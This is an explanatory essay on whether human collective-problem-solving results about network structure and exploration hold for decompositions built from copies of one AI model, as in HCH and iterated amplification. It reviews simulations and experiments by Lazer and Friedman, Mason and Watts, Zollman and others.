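# Do findings about human communication networks hold for decompositions built from copies of one AI model?

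## What is being compared with what?

Researchers who study collective problem solving give a group a shared task, control who can see whose results, and measure how well the group does. In an experiment by Mason and Watts (2012), sixteen people searched a hidden map for its most valuable spot. In each of fifteen rounds, every player picked a point, learned its value, and saw the choices and scores of three others. Mason and Watts reported that groups scored higher when information passed through fewer links to get from one player to another. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, gave the same task to sixteen copies of one language model. Almost every copy chose the exact centre of the map first unless the instructions asked for a random first choice.

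Copies of one AI model start with far less variety than a group of people, who bring different hunches about where to look and different habits of searching. Some proposals for supervising AI nevertheless split hard questions among many copies of a single model, and many current agent systems work similarly. The question is whether findings about groups of people still hold for groups of copies, especially copies arranged as a tree.

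### Networks, exploration and rugged problems

A communication network is a pattern of who can receive information from whom. A link joins two members who can see each other's results, and the distance between two members is the smallest number of links on any route between them. The average path length is the mean of these distances over all pairs:

ℓ = Σ d(u, v) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of members, d(u, v) is the distance from member u to member v, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different members. Four people in a line, A–B–C–D, form six pairs with distances of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the average is 10/6, or about 1.67. Adding a link from A to D turns the line into a ring and lowers the average to 8/6, or about 1.33. Researchers call a network with a short average path length efficient, which describes how fast news can spread but not the quality of what the group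 finds.

The map game uses eight networks. In each one, every player has exactly three neighbours, which makes 24 links, but the average path length ranges from 2.20 to 3.87 across the networks. The arrangement of the links therefore varies while the amount each player sees stays the same. Players see only what their neighbours chose and earned, so a player two links away from someone who finds a good spot learns of it only after the player in between has gone there.

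Exploration means searching for new solutions, and exploitation means using or refining the best solution known so far. Suppose that after five rounds a player's best point has a payoff of 78. If she returns to it for a certain 78, or tries a point right beside it, she is exploiting. If she tries a corner of the map that nobody has visited, she is exploring, and her payoff will probably be lower that round. Players are rewarded for the sum of all payoffs, so exploration is worthwhile for her only if enough rounds remain to make up the loss by using what she finds. In a group, her neighbours can also use what she finds without having to explore themselves.

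How much a group needs to explore depends on the shape of the problem. Suppose eight positions in a row are worth 10, 40, 80, 35, 20, 60, 100 and 55. A player who stands on the 80 and tests only the adjacent positions finds 40 and 35, and so has no reason to move. The 100 is four steps away, across a dip. A rugged problem has many solutions like the 80, which are better than all their near variants but not the best overall. The hardest maps that He and colleagues built have one peak worth 100 and eight lower peaks worth between 70 and 85. About half of the positions on those maps are worth 20 or less. A group that agrees too early on such a map can settle on a lower peak.

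### A question split among copies

A copy here means one running instance of a model. In a decomposition tree, a call to a model splits a question, passes the parts to further calls and combines their answers.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The question at the top of the tree, which design is better, splits into three parts: how useful each design would be, what each would cost in total, and what risks or problems each carries. A separate copy takes each part. The copy with the cost question can split it again into construction costs, maintenance costs and harm to the city's landscape. The copy that receives the construction question can look for comparable projects and estimate what those cost. Splitting stops when the questions are small enough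 to answer directly. The answers then pass back up the tree, and the top call has to weigh usefulness against cost and risk, which takes value judgements, for instance about which risks are acceptable.

The parts of a question can depend on one another. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short account of the same work, splits the problem of defending a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. A copy can work out little about the interaction until other copies have described the attacks. In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, the sub-questions are asked one after another, so later ones can take earlier answers into account.

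### HCH and iterated amplification

Paul Christiano named an idealised tree of this kind HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. No single Hugh thinks for very long, but the tree as a whole may do an enormous amount of thinking. Christiano proposed HCH as his most precise description of a person's enlightened judgement, and acknowledged that it had many problems. Nobody can build it as described, because it requires perfect imitation and an infinitely deep tree.

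Iterated amplification is a training method that aims to approximate such a tree with a real model. It begins with a human expert, H, and an untrained model, X. The expert splits a question, copies of X answer the parts, and the expert combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues call this combined system Amplify^H(X). They train X to predict the system's answers, then rebuild the system with the improved X and repeat. At first X answers randomly, so the expert gets no help and X can learn only what the expert manages alone. Once X can answer those simple questions, the expert can use its answers to work out slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer.

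Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calls the training step distillation and writes the loop as A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), repeated. In her example of a personal assistant, the human asks one copy to schedule a client's team meetings, another to handle the lunch order and another the personal budget, then combines the results. If all goes well, training ends with a single model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the expert. Training does not preserve the tree, and the finished model may reach its answers by different steps. But the tree's answers are the training data, at least in the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, so a solution the tree never produces is not in that data.

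### What copies share and what can differ

Copies share their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model in the map game, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion of them. The weights determine the probability of every possible continuation of an input, so two copies given the same input have the same probabilities. Copies also share everything else that training has put into the weights, including the model's knowledge and errors, its habits of approach, and its preference for some answers over others.

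That leaves five things that can differ:

- the prompt, meaning the instructions and the question
- the context, meaning any other text or data that the copy receives
- the tools that the copy can call
- the history of what it has already tried and observed
- the random draws that turn probabilities into actual output

Not all of these vary in every system. In the map game each round is a fresh call with no memory of earlier rounds, so He and colleagues resend everything each time. All sixteen copies receive the same instructions, and each also receives its own number in the network, its own past choices and payoffs, and those of its three neighbours. In the first round there are no past choices or payoffs to send, so only the network numbers and the random draws can make the copies choose differently. If all sixteen pick the same point, they earn the same payoff, and their histories are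 still identical when the second round begins. Sixteen human players would also start with no history in the game, but they would have different life experiences.

The setting that controls the random draws is the temperature. A language model produces text in small pieces, and for each piece it computes a score z for every candidate. The probability of candidate i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

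where T is the temperature. Suppose three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5 the leading candidate rises to about 87 per cent, and at 2 it falls to about 51. As the temperature approaches zero, the model produces its most probable output nearly every time, and copies with the same input give the same answer.

A higher temperature makes two copies less likely to make the same choice, but it does not change the order of the candidates or give any copy knowledge that the others lack. He et al. report running the model at medium reasoning effort but do not give a temperature, so their results do not show how much temperature contributed to the common first choice.

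### Why the difference matters

The argument for decomposition rests partly on evidence about human groups. Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy computational tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, with a hand-written program in place of the human who splits the questions. Models trained this way learned the tasks almost as fast as models trained directly on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments could not show whether people can usefully split real questions. For real questions, they argue by analogy that because organisations often outperform individuals, a coordinated set of copies of a model should be able to outperform one copy. Cotra makes a similar argument in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, pointing to chief executives who get far more done through a large team than they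 could alone.

Christiano and colleagues also list reasons why copies should be easier to coordinate than people. Copies have no office politics or conflicting preferences, and they can work one after another when a task cannot easily be done in parallel. These are real advantages, but the list leaves out the fact that members of an organisation differ from one another, while copies mostly do not. If an organisation succeeds partly because one member tries what another would have passed over, copies may lack that advantage. A tree of copies that explores less than a human group of the same size will do worse than the human evidence suggests.

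In the transit question, the top call might prompt ten copies to list risks in the same design. Ten planners with different careers would probably produce rather different lists, but the copies may all produce much the same one. If so, the top call receives ten reports that closely agree, and nothing in them shows that a risk is missing.

The damage depends on what one expects of the tree. Christiano and colleagues require only that the copies together do better than a single copy, and they count a 10 per cent improvement from ten copies as enough for a useful training signal. Very similar copies could meet that standard through division of labour alone, since one can work on costs while another works on risks. The damage could be much greater if the tree is meant to stand in for a team of experts or for a person's long reflection. It also depends on the kind of question, since adding up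 known costs takes little exploration, whereas finding a risk that nobody has listed takes a good deal.

A direct test would give groups of equal size the same problem, network and number of attempts, and vary only the membership. People and copies of a model differ in skill and memory as well as in variety, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of being alike. Isolating it requires another group, made up of different models of about the same ability. In the map game, exploration can be measured as the average distance between the players' choices in a given round. On the grid that He and colleagues used, with 101 points on each side, random choices are about 52 units apart on average, and an average near zero means that the whole group has chosen nearly the same point. Search quality can be measured by the average payoff over all rounds and by whether anyone finds a point worth at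 least 99 out of 100.

Does each effect that researchers have found in human networks appear in the same direction, and at a similar size, when every member is a copy of one model? If an effect shrinks or disappears, does it return when the experimenter raises the temperature or gives the copies different prompts or roles? With a fixed number of calls, does a tree of copies find as many distinct good solutions as a tree of different models, or of different people?

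## What did the human studies find about networks and exploration?

Much of this research responds to a surprising result from a computer simulation, in which groups working on hard problems could end up with worse solutions when their members heard of each other's successes sooner. Some later experiments with people agreed with the simulation, and others found the opposite. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how members use the information they receive.

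### The hare and the tortoise

The simulation first appeared in a working paper by Lazer and Friedman (2005), *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, and the journal version followed in 2007. Each simulated agent holds one solution to a shared problem, written as a string of zeros and ones, and each string has a payoff. In every round, an agent follows the same rule:

1. It compares its own payoff with those of its neighbours.
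2. If any neighbour has a higher payoff, it copies the solution of the best one.
3. If no neighbour is ahead, it changes one digit of its own solution and keeps the change only if the payoff rises.

An agent therefore explores only when nobody it can see is doing better.

Lazer and Friedman found that on complex problems, groups in more efficient networks did better in the short run and worse in the long run. In a fully connected network, where every agent is linked to every other, all agents can copy the best early solution in a single round and then search from the same place. When agents see only their neighbors, that solution takes many rounds to spread. Agents it has not yet reached keep improving their own solutions, one of which may turn out to be better.

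Suppose again that eight positions in a row are worth 10, 40, 80, 35, 20, 60, 100 and 55. Ann stands on the 80 and Ben on the 20, and each can test the positions on either side. If they see each other's payoffs from the start, Ben copies Ann in the first round, and their average stays at 80 because both adjacent positions are worse. If they cannot see each other's payoffs, Ben moves to the 60 in the first round, for an average of 70, and to the 100 in the second, for an average of 90. Once they make contact, Ann copies him and both have 100. Ben found the 100 only because he could not see Ann's 80 while he was searching.

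The result depends on the rule the agents follow. They copy whenever a neighbour has a higher payoff, and they never accept a lower payoff in order to explore other solutions. People may not behave this way.

### Experiments with people

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked people to guess numbers and showed them the scores of their own and their neighbours' guesses. In one experiment, group members tended to converge on similar answers even though an equally good alternative existed, so imitation reduced variety without improving the answers. Goldstone and colleagues (2013), in *Learning along with others*, describe experiments and simulations in which the best network depended on how hard the search was. On harder problems, networks that kept links local did better, which is roughly what Lazer and Friedman would predict.

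Mason and Watts (2012) found in *Collaborative learning in networks* that efficient networks outperformed inefficient ones in a map game, a kind of problem that researchers had thought would favour inefficient networks. Across 256 web-based experiments, groups that shared information did better on average than people who explored independently, because good solutions could spread. Players in the efficient networks also explored more, whereas in Lazer and Friedman's model the inefficient network kept exploration going.

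The advantage may not extend to every measure of success, since a group can earn more over fifteen rounds without being more likely to find the best point on the map. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014), a simulation study, notes that Mason and Watts found no significant difference between networks in the probability of success.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, returned to the question with 180 people trained in statistics, who chose which variables to include in a model that predicted, for example, a company's weekly sales. With 14 variables to choose from, there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible models. Brackbill and Centola ran eight trials of fifteen rounds, seven with groups of ten and one with groups of twenty. In each trial, two groups received the same problem and starting solutions. One group was fully connected.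 In the other, people formed a ring and each saw the solutions of their four nearest neighbors. With ten members, the average path length is about 1.67 in this ring and 1 in the fully connected group. A leader board in the fully connected group showed only the top four solutions, so people in both groups had the same amount to read.

In the first round, 64 per cent of people in the fully connected groups copied the best available solution, and these groups' average solution was 69 per cent better than that of the rings. By the last round, the rings had a better average solution and a better top solution in all eight trials. Their top solutions were 20 per cent better on average. The rings found the best possible model in four trials, while the fully connected groups never found it. People in the two kinds of group explored equally often, but the rings discovered 36 per cent more distinct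 solutions because their members were searching from different places.

All eight pairs gave results in the same direction, which produces a p-value of 0.008, the lowest the test can give with eight pairs. But eight pairs are few, and the design made people behave much like Lazer and Friedman's agents. Participants could add or remove one variable at a time or copy someone else's whole model, and the system undid any change that made their model worse. Brackbill and Centola chose these restrictions to test the theory under its own assumptions, and they argue that organisations often face similar pressure to improve at every step. The experiment is good evidence that slow communication helps people who search this way, but weaker evidence about people who can jump anywhere, as the players in the map game could.

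### How members choose whom to copy

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, obtained both results from one simulation by changing how the agents learn. They placed 100 agents in ten different networks and ran each combination of network, problem and learning rule 1,000 times, for 200 steps each time. One network was fully connected, and another linked each agent to the 19 nearest. They built the other eight using Mason and Watts's method. They started with a random network, swapped links without changing any agent's number of neighbours, and kept the swaps that moved a chosen property of the network towards its maximum or minimum.

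A solution in the simulation is a string of 15 digits, and its payoff P is the average of the digits' contributions. On the simple problem each digit contributes independently, so an agent can improve them one at a time. On the complex problem each contribution depends on other digits too, so a change that improves one can spoil several others. Barkoczi and Galesic also used Lazer and Friedman's method of spreading out the scores:

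score = (P / P_max)⁸

where P_max is the payoff of the best solution. A solution with 90 per cent of the maximum payoff scores about 0.43, and one with 70 per cent scores about 0.06. Most solutions are therefore mediocre and only a few are very good.

Each agent looks at a small sample of its contacts. Under the best-member rule, it considers the solution with the highest payoff in the sample. Under the conformity rule, it considers the most common one. In both cases it switches only if that solution beats its own, and otherwise it tries changing one digit. Suppose an agent with a payoff of 70 looks at three contacts. Two of them share a solution worth 60, and the third has one worth 80. Under the best-member rule, the agent switches to the solution worth 80. Under the conformity rule, it considers the one worth 60, finds it worse than its own, and keeps exploring by changing a digit.

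In Barkoczi and Galesic's study, groups did better in inefficient networks when agents followed the best member, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, and better in efficient networks when agents conformed, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. Barkoczi and Galesic measured inefficiency by the network's diameter, the largest distance between any two members. The correlation between diameter and average payoff was 0.83 under the best-member rule and −0.77 under conformity. Several of the ten networks have the same diameter, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the change of sign is clear.

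The explanation is how fast solutions spread. Under the best-member rule, agents copy a moderately good solution as soon as they see one agent using it, and an inefficient network delays this. Under conformity, a new solution spreads only after several agents hold it, so the group already converges slowly. An inefficient network slows convergence further and keeps good solutions from reaching the agents who could use them.

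On the complex problem, agents that sampled three contacts did better in the long run than agents that sampled nine, under either rule, because the smaller sample gave them less reliable information and kept them exploring for longer. Agents that used conformity with a sample of three got the highest payoffs, above those of agents that searched alone. On the simple problem, every rule eventually led to the best solution, and following the best member was the fastest.

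Barkoczi and Galesic point to some evidence that people in Mason and Watts's map game conformed. Players were disproportionately likely to copy a point when two or three of their neighbours had chosen it. Brackbill and Centola's leader board ranked solutions by quality, which encouraged people to follow the best member. Both experiments fit the explanation, but neither tested it by assigning people to different rules. Barkoczi and Galesic acknowledge that they do not know exactly which strategies the players used. They also gave every agent in a group the same rule, whereas people in a group probably use a mixture.

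### Copying and collaborating

In all these models, an agent can get a solution from a neighbour but cannot get help with its own. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, added a second kind of communication. Their sixteen agents search a map of 100 by 100 cells. They generated the map with Mason and Watts's procedure, which places one hill at random and adds random noise to create many smaller peaks. Every agent and every cell has one of 100 skills, assigned at random. An agent sees the payoffs of the cells next to it and of any cell within a distance of six that matches its skill.

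An agent that copies moves to its best neighbour's cell if that cell is better than any the agent can see. An agent that collaborates stays where it is and learns the payoffs of nearby cells that match its neighbours' skills, much like asking a colleague what she would try next in the same position. About 100 cells lie within range beyond the adjacent ones, so each skill reveals roughly one extra cell. An agent in the middle of a line has two neighbours and gains about two extra cells by collaborating, while an agent in a fully connected group has fifteen neighbours and gains up to about fifteen.

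Akçakır and colleagues varied the probability that an agent collaborates instead of copying, and compared a fully connected network with a line, where the average path length for sixteen agents is about 5.67. When agents only copied, groups in the line did better. When agents only collaborated, fully connected groups did better in both average payoff and best solution. Adding random links to the line lowered the average payoff of groups that copied and raised it for groups that collaborated. Collaboration has an advantage because the agents in the model start with different skills.

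In the model, the best solution that groups found on complex maps was worse when they only copied than when the same number of agents worked alone, because copying reduced the number of places the group searched. But copying raised the average payoff, since agents doing badly could take over a better solution. A design team that will build only one of its designs may care only about the best solution, but the average matters more if every member has to live on what he or she finds.

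Akçakır and colleagues present their model as resolving the conflict between Lazer and Friedman's findings and those of Mason and Watts. The model resolves the theoretical conflict better than it explains the experiment, because players in the map game could not ask anyone for advice about their own position and so did not collaborate in the model's sense. They could use a neighbour's point as a hint about where to look instead of copying it exactly, which is perhaps an intermediate case. Barkoczi and Galesic's explanation is closer to what the players are known to have done.

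Akçakır and colleagues suggest an experiment that limits people to copying, to test whether slower communication then performs better. Brackbill and Centola had already run a similar experiment, in which participants could adopt a neighbour's model but not discuss it. The slower networks performed better every time.

### Facts and theories

Efficiency may not be the only property of the network that matters. Centola (2022), in *The network science of collective intelligence*, a review of the field, treats average path length as the main influence on how well groups solve problems. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, concentrate on clustering, the degree to which a person's neighbours also have links to one another. For a person with k neighbours it is

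C = (links among the neighbours) / [k(k − 1)/2]

If two of a person's three neighbours have a link to each other, and the third has a link to neither, C is 1/3.

Shore and colleagues argue that groups explore both for facts and for theories that explain them, and that clustering affects the two differently. In their example, market analysts can collect new data if they know what their colleagues already have, but knowing their colleagues' forecasts makes them more likely to repeat those forecasts. Many did so before 2008, when they agreed that the level of American mortgage debt was sustainable.

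To test this, Shore and colleagues gave groups of sixteen people 25 minutes to predict who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target would be, and where and when it would happen. Each problem contained between 69 and 83 facts, which participants found by searching for keywords. They could pass facts to their neighbours, add comments, and record an answer to each question. The software counted facts and answers separately, so the researchers could measure both kinds of exploration in the same group.

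Shore and colleagues compared four networks: a "caveman" network of tight clusters with few links between them, a rewired version in which some of those links go elsewhere and break up the clusters, a hierarchy, and a lattice in which people are linked to those nearest them. The caveman network and the hierarchy had the most clustering, and groups in them solved the problems best. With the number of neighbours held constant, people in clusters did not search more often, but groups in the caveman network found fewer duplicate facts than groups in the lattice or the rewired network. Groups in the caveman network also recorded fewer distinct theories. Individuals in the most clustered positions did no better than anyone else, so the benefit went to the group as a whole.

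Clustering worked better here because avoiding duplicate searches helped more than having many theories. The puzzle had a definite answer, which people could reach by collecting enough facts. Clustering could do worse on a task that depends mainly on interpretation.

Shore and colleagues also use clustering to reinterpret the earlier dispute. The networks that Mason and Watts called inefficient were highly clustered locally, and people often copy a solution more readily when several of their contacts share it. On this view, the players explored less because of the clustering, and the long paths were incidental. Brackbill and Centola's experiment also fits this view. C is 1/2 in a ring where everyone sees the four nearest people and 1 in a fully connected group. The ring therefore had less clustering as well as longer paths, and we can't tell from its success which of the two made the difference.

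### Networks with a centre

The oldest experiments in this field tested the star, a network in which everyone communicates through one central person. Later experiments mostly leave it out. Shore and colleagues recount that Alex Bavelas and Harold Leavitt studied groups of five at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1950. On tasks that required people to pool information, groups in a star did better than groups in which everyone could communicate with everyone else. The central person received all the information and could send the answer back out. But each message could go to only one person at a time, which made the fully connected network harder to use than a meeting or a shared document would be.

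A centralised network can also help a group that has to change its mind. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports that people at the edge of such a network remained relatively independent and were less likely to get stuck on an early consensus. The people at the centre learned from them and quickly spread the correct answer. The benefit appeared only when links ran in both directions.

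### Working apart and then together

Groups can also change who communicates with whom while they work. The review *Collective minds* summarises an experiment by Derex and Boyd (2016) that asked groups of six to discover virtual chemical compounds at three successive levels. Some groups worked together throughout, while others worked in three pairs and exchanged members twice. The groups that worked in pairs reached higher levels. A pair can pursue a line of discovery that a larger group would have abandoned, and a member who moves can bring its results to people who have been working on something else. In the map game, by contrast, a group can only choose between solutions, not combine two into a better one.

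Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three people the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Some groups saw each other's routes in every round, some at intervals, and some never. Groups in constant contact had better average solutions than groups without contact, but found the shortest route less often. Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route about as often as groups without contact, and their average was close to that of groups in constant contact.

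Akçakır and colleagues' simulation gives a similar result when agents change how they communicate. They let agents collaborate for the first few of ten rounds and only copy for the rest. With at least one round of collaboration, the fully connected network beat the line in both average and best payoff. Agents could use each other's skills to search widely before anyone copied, and in the fully connected network a single round of copying then gave everyone the best solution found. In the line, groups that began copying too late ran out of rounds before the best solution reached everyone.

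### No network is best for every task

How much the network matters depends on the difficulty of the task. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* compares a line with a fully connected network on 100 random travelling salesperson problems at each of several sizes. The network made the most difference at intermediate difficulty. On very easy problems, agents can find the answer however they communicate. On very hard ones, sharing a promising partial solution does not help much because it gives little indication of where the best solution lies. An experiment that finds no effect of the network may have used a problem that was too easy or too hard to show one.

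Some tasks also reward agreement itself. In the graph-colouring experiments that Shore and colleagues review, people had to choose colours that matched or differed from their neighbours' choices, and more links generally helped because people needed to know what others were doing. No single network is best for all three kinds of task: reaching agreement, collecting facts and searching a rugged map. A more recent model, *Heterogeneous learning strategies interact with social network structure and problem complexity*, also assumes that results depend on learning strategies and the problem as well as the network.

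For a given task, whether more links help or hurt depends on how members use what they see. More links tend to hurt on rugged problems when members stop their own search and copy the best solution they can see. More links can help when members wait for several others to agree, or use what they learn to improve their own solution. Most of the evidence about these habits comes from simulations in which researchers chose the rule members followed. Akçakır and colleagues regard it as an open question when real problem solvers copy and when they collaborate.

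## Which of these findings need members who differ, and in what?

A network can preserve or eliminate variety in a group, but it cannot create it. In most of the studies so far, the researchers built in variety at the start, often as a minor detail of the set-up. Copies of one model would need the same kind of variety to produce the same result, and some kinds are much easier to supply than others.

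### Five kinds of difference

Take the row of eight positions again, worth 10, 40, 80, 35, 20, 60, 100 and 55, and two people who are looking for the highest value. They can differ in five ways:

- Starting point: one begins on the 80 and the other on the 60. If both test only adjacent positions, the first stays where she is and the second reaches the 100.
- Information: both stand on the 80, but one has heard that the seventh position is worth more than 90.
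- Prior belief: both stand on the 20 and have time to test one side. Neither has seen any other value, but one expects high values to the left and the other expects them to the right.
- Method: both stand on the 80. One tests adjacent positions and finds nothing better, while the other tests positions four steps away and finds the 100 at once.
- Random draws during search: both stand on the 20 and toss a coin to decide which side to test. Heads leads to the 35 and then the 80, where the search gets stuck. Tails leads to the 60 and then the 100.

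Information and prior belief are easy to confuse. One person can pass information to another in a message, and then both have it. A prior belief is what someone expects before seeing the evidence, so two people with different priors can read the same evidence and still disagree.

The best network can depend on how members differ. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated groups whose members differed either in ability or in knowledge. When agents differed in ability, groups did best in both the short and long run if agents with different abilities were mixed together. Groups whose agents differed in knowledge did best in the long run if neighbours knew similar things, because this kept the group as a whole diverse for longer.

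### One rule for every agent

All of Lazer and Friedman's agents follow the same rule, and none has private information about the problem or beliefs about where good solutions lie. They differ only in the solution they start with and in which digit they change at random. The advantage of slow networks in this simulation therefore doesn't depend on differences in method or knowledge. A group of copies that followed the same rule would show it too, provided each copy had its own starting solution.

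The members of each group in Barkoczi and Galesic's simulation also shared one rule, and the network still affected their results. A shared rule for copying others therefore doesn't prevent network effects among copies of one model, although the direction of the effect depends on the rule.

Random draws are a weaker substitute for different starting points. Suppose sixteen agents all begin with the same string of fifteen binary digits, and each changes one digit at random. They try about ten different changes on average, so they do not stay identical. But each new string differs from the original in only one digit, whereas two randomly chosen strings differ in seven or eight. On a rugged problem, agents that begin so close together may all climb the same peak.

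A small calculation shows how much the starting points can matter. Suppose one starting point in ten leads to the best solution, and sixteen agents search by a fixed rule with no random draws. If all sixteen begin at the same randomly chosen point, they follow the same path, and the group finds the best solution 10 per cent of the time. If each begins at its own randomly chosen point, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

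1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.815

or 81.5 per cent. The average agent does no better, since 1.6 of the sixteen reach the best solution on average in both cases. The identical agents succeed or fail together, while the independent ones spread their successes across many more attempts.

A little independence does not help much. If each agent takes a common starting point nine times in ten and otherwise picks its own, the group succeeds about 23 per cent of the time. The success rate rises to about 60 per cent if agents take the common point only half the time.

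The figure of 81.5 per cent assumes that all sixteen agents finish their searches. If they copy one another along the way, some searches end early, and how many depends on the network. When the agents all start from the same solution, they all carry out the same search. Each agent sees neighbours with its own solution and payoff, so it has nothing to copy, and all the agents make the same next change and remain identical. A line, a ring and a fully connected group therefore all succeed 10 per cent of the time.

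### Scientists choosing between two treatments

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, found a similar advantage for slow communication among members who gather evidence and update their beliefs. He published a simple version of his model in 2007 and a more general one in 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with a medical example.

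A group of clinicians treats a disease with drug A, which works half the time. A new drug, B, works with probability 0.5 + δ. The clinicians know that B is either better than A by δ or worse by δ, but not which. Each of them starts with a random degree of belief, c, between 0 and 1, that B is better. Every round has three steps:

1. A clinician whose c is above 0.5 gives B to n patients. One whose c is below 0.5 gives A to n patients.
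2. She sees her own results and those of her neighbours.
3. She revises c by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Results from A do not affect anyone's belief about B, because everyone already knows how well A works. If s of the n patients on B recover, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × [(0.5 + δ) / (0.5 − δ)]^(2s − n)

where the odds are c / (1 − c). Suppose δ is 0.01 and one clinician gives B to 100 patients, of whom only 45 recover. That is bad luck, since 51 should recover on average, but a result at least this bad happens about one time in seven. It multiplies the odds by about 0.67. On this evidence alone, anyone who was less than about 60 per cent confident in B now gives it up.

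In a fully connected group of ten, all nine colleagues see the bad result, and those with weak confidence in B abandon it together. If everyone abandons B, nobody collects any more evidence about it and the group never discovers its mistake. In a ring, each clinician sees only the results of the two beside her, so most of the group does not see the bad result. Some clinicians keep using B, and their later results can persuade those who gave up to return to it. Zollman compared a ring, a wheel with one member at the hub, and a fully connected group, and also tested every possible network of six agents. He found that groups with fewer links took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better option.

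Zollman takes a real example from the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer looked for bacteria in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found none living there. Most researchers then dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that does not show the bacterium well. The theory recovered only after Robin Warren and Barry Marshall returned to it about 25 years later. If fewer researchers had known of Palmer's study, some might have kept looking.

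Stronger beliefs can have the same effect as fewer links. A clinician who is 99 per cent sure that B is better would need to see twelve results as bad as 45 in 100 before giving it up. A fully connected group with a few such members keeps testing B no matter how quickly bad results spread.

In his 2010 version, Zollman tested this idea with beliefs that cover every possible success rate. Two numbers, α and β, describe each belief, and the expected success rate is α / (α + β). After s successes in n trials, α becomes α + s and β becomes β + n − s. The larger the starting values, the less new results change the belief. If α and β both start at 2, then 450 successes in 1,000 trials lower the expected rate from 0.5 to 0.45. If both start at 2,000, the same result lowers it only to 0.49.

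Zollman ran groups of seven and raised the maximum starting value of α and β. Up to about 1,000, the ring remained the most reliable network. At around 3,000 the three networks were about equally reliable, and beyond that the fully connected group was the most reliable. As the maximum rose, groups in the sparser networks more often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds, because their members held strong opinions and saw too little evidence to change them.

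The model's finding depends on some difference in prior belief, but also on random variation in results. If ten clinicians draw their starting beliefs independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that all ten start below 0.5, and so use A for ever whatever the network, is 1 in 1,024. For ten copies that share a single belief drawn in the same way, it is 1 in 2. In the other half of cases, the copies all begin with B, but their results still differ because their patients differ, so a sparse network can protect them from bad luck as before.

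Copies could also produce results that are not independent, for instance by running the same calculation with no random draws. Suppose ten copies are each 80 per cent confident in B and all obtain the same 45 successes in 100. If each copy treats every result it sees as separate evidence, confidence falls to about 55 per cent in the ring, where the copies keep testing B, and to about 7 per cent in the fully connected group, where they stop. The extra links make the copies more certain but give them no more information. Identical members can therefore perform differently in different networks if they count repeated results as independent evidence.

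### When fewer links stop helping

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor ran Zollman's model over a much wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each. Zollman had given B a success rate of 0.501, barely above A's 0.5. In their runs with ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group fell below two percentage points when B's success rate was 0.51. It disappeared from 0.525 upwards, where the agents in both networks almost always found the better option.

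Larger groups also gain less from the ring. With 100 agents and B back at 0.501, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time and the ring 100 per cent. The fully connected group took 20 rounds on average, and the ring took 1,977. The ring's advantage was greatest in small groups that compared very similar options and collected little evidence in each round. The fully connected group was not more reliable than the ring in any of the settings.

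Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that people should be less confident that real research communities would benefit from communicating less, since nobody knows whether those communities fall in the narrow range where communicating less helps. They also point out that it would be strange to restrict the flow of evidence when evidence is scarce. Members could see all the evidence and still avoid an early mistake if they were more stubborn, explored more, or demanded more data before deciding.

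This criticism weakens the case for sparse networks much more than the case for variety. Zollman claimed more generally that a group needs what he called transient diversity, a spread of approaches that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. Rosenstock and colleagues accept that this claim held in all the models they discuss. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, another simulation study, examines whether such diversity is decisive for efficient inquiry and what produces it. The second question matters more for copies.

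### Other ways to delay agreement

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many seemingly unrelated ways of improving group decisions work by increasing the variety of solutions in the group before it agrees. People who are slow to change their habits, garbled messages, and networks with few links can each do this, either by widening the search for solutions or by slowing their spread.

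In simulations based on Zollman's model, groups can also benefit when members have a mild bias towards evidence that fits their beliefs, when two subgroups moderately distrust each other, or when a funding body pays some researchers to test a theory that most of their colleagues consider unpromising. All of these measures slow the group down, and if they are too strong the group may never agree.

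The difference between widening a search and slowing the spread of solutions matters a great deal for copies. Stubbornness, distrust and missing links slow the spread, which helps a group keep alternatives that some members already favour. Stubborn copies that start with the same belief would all hold on to that belief. The funding body's approach could work even if everyone started with the same opinion, because someone outside the group decides who tests what.

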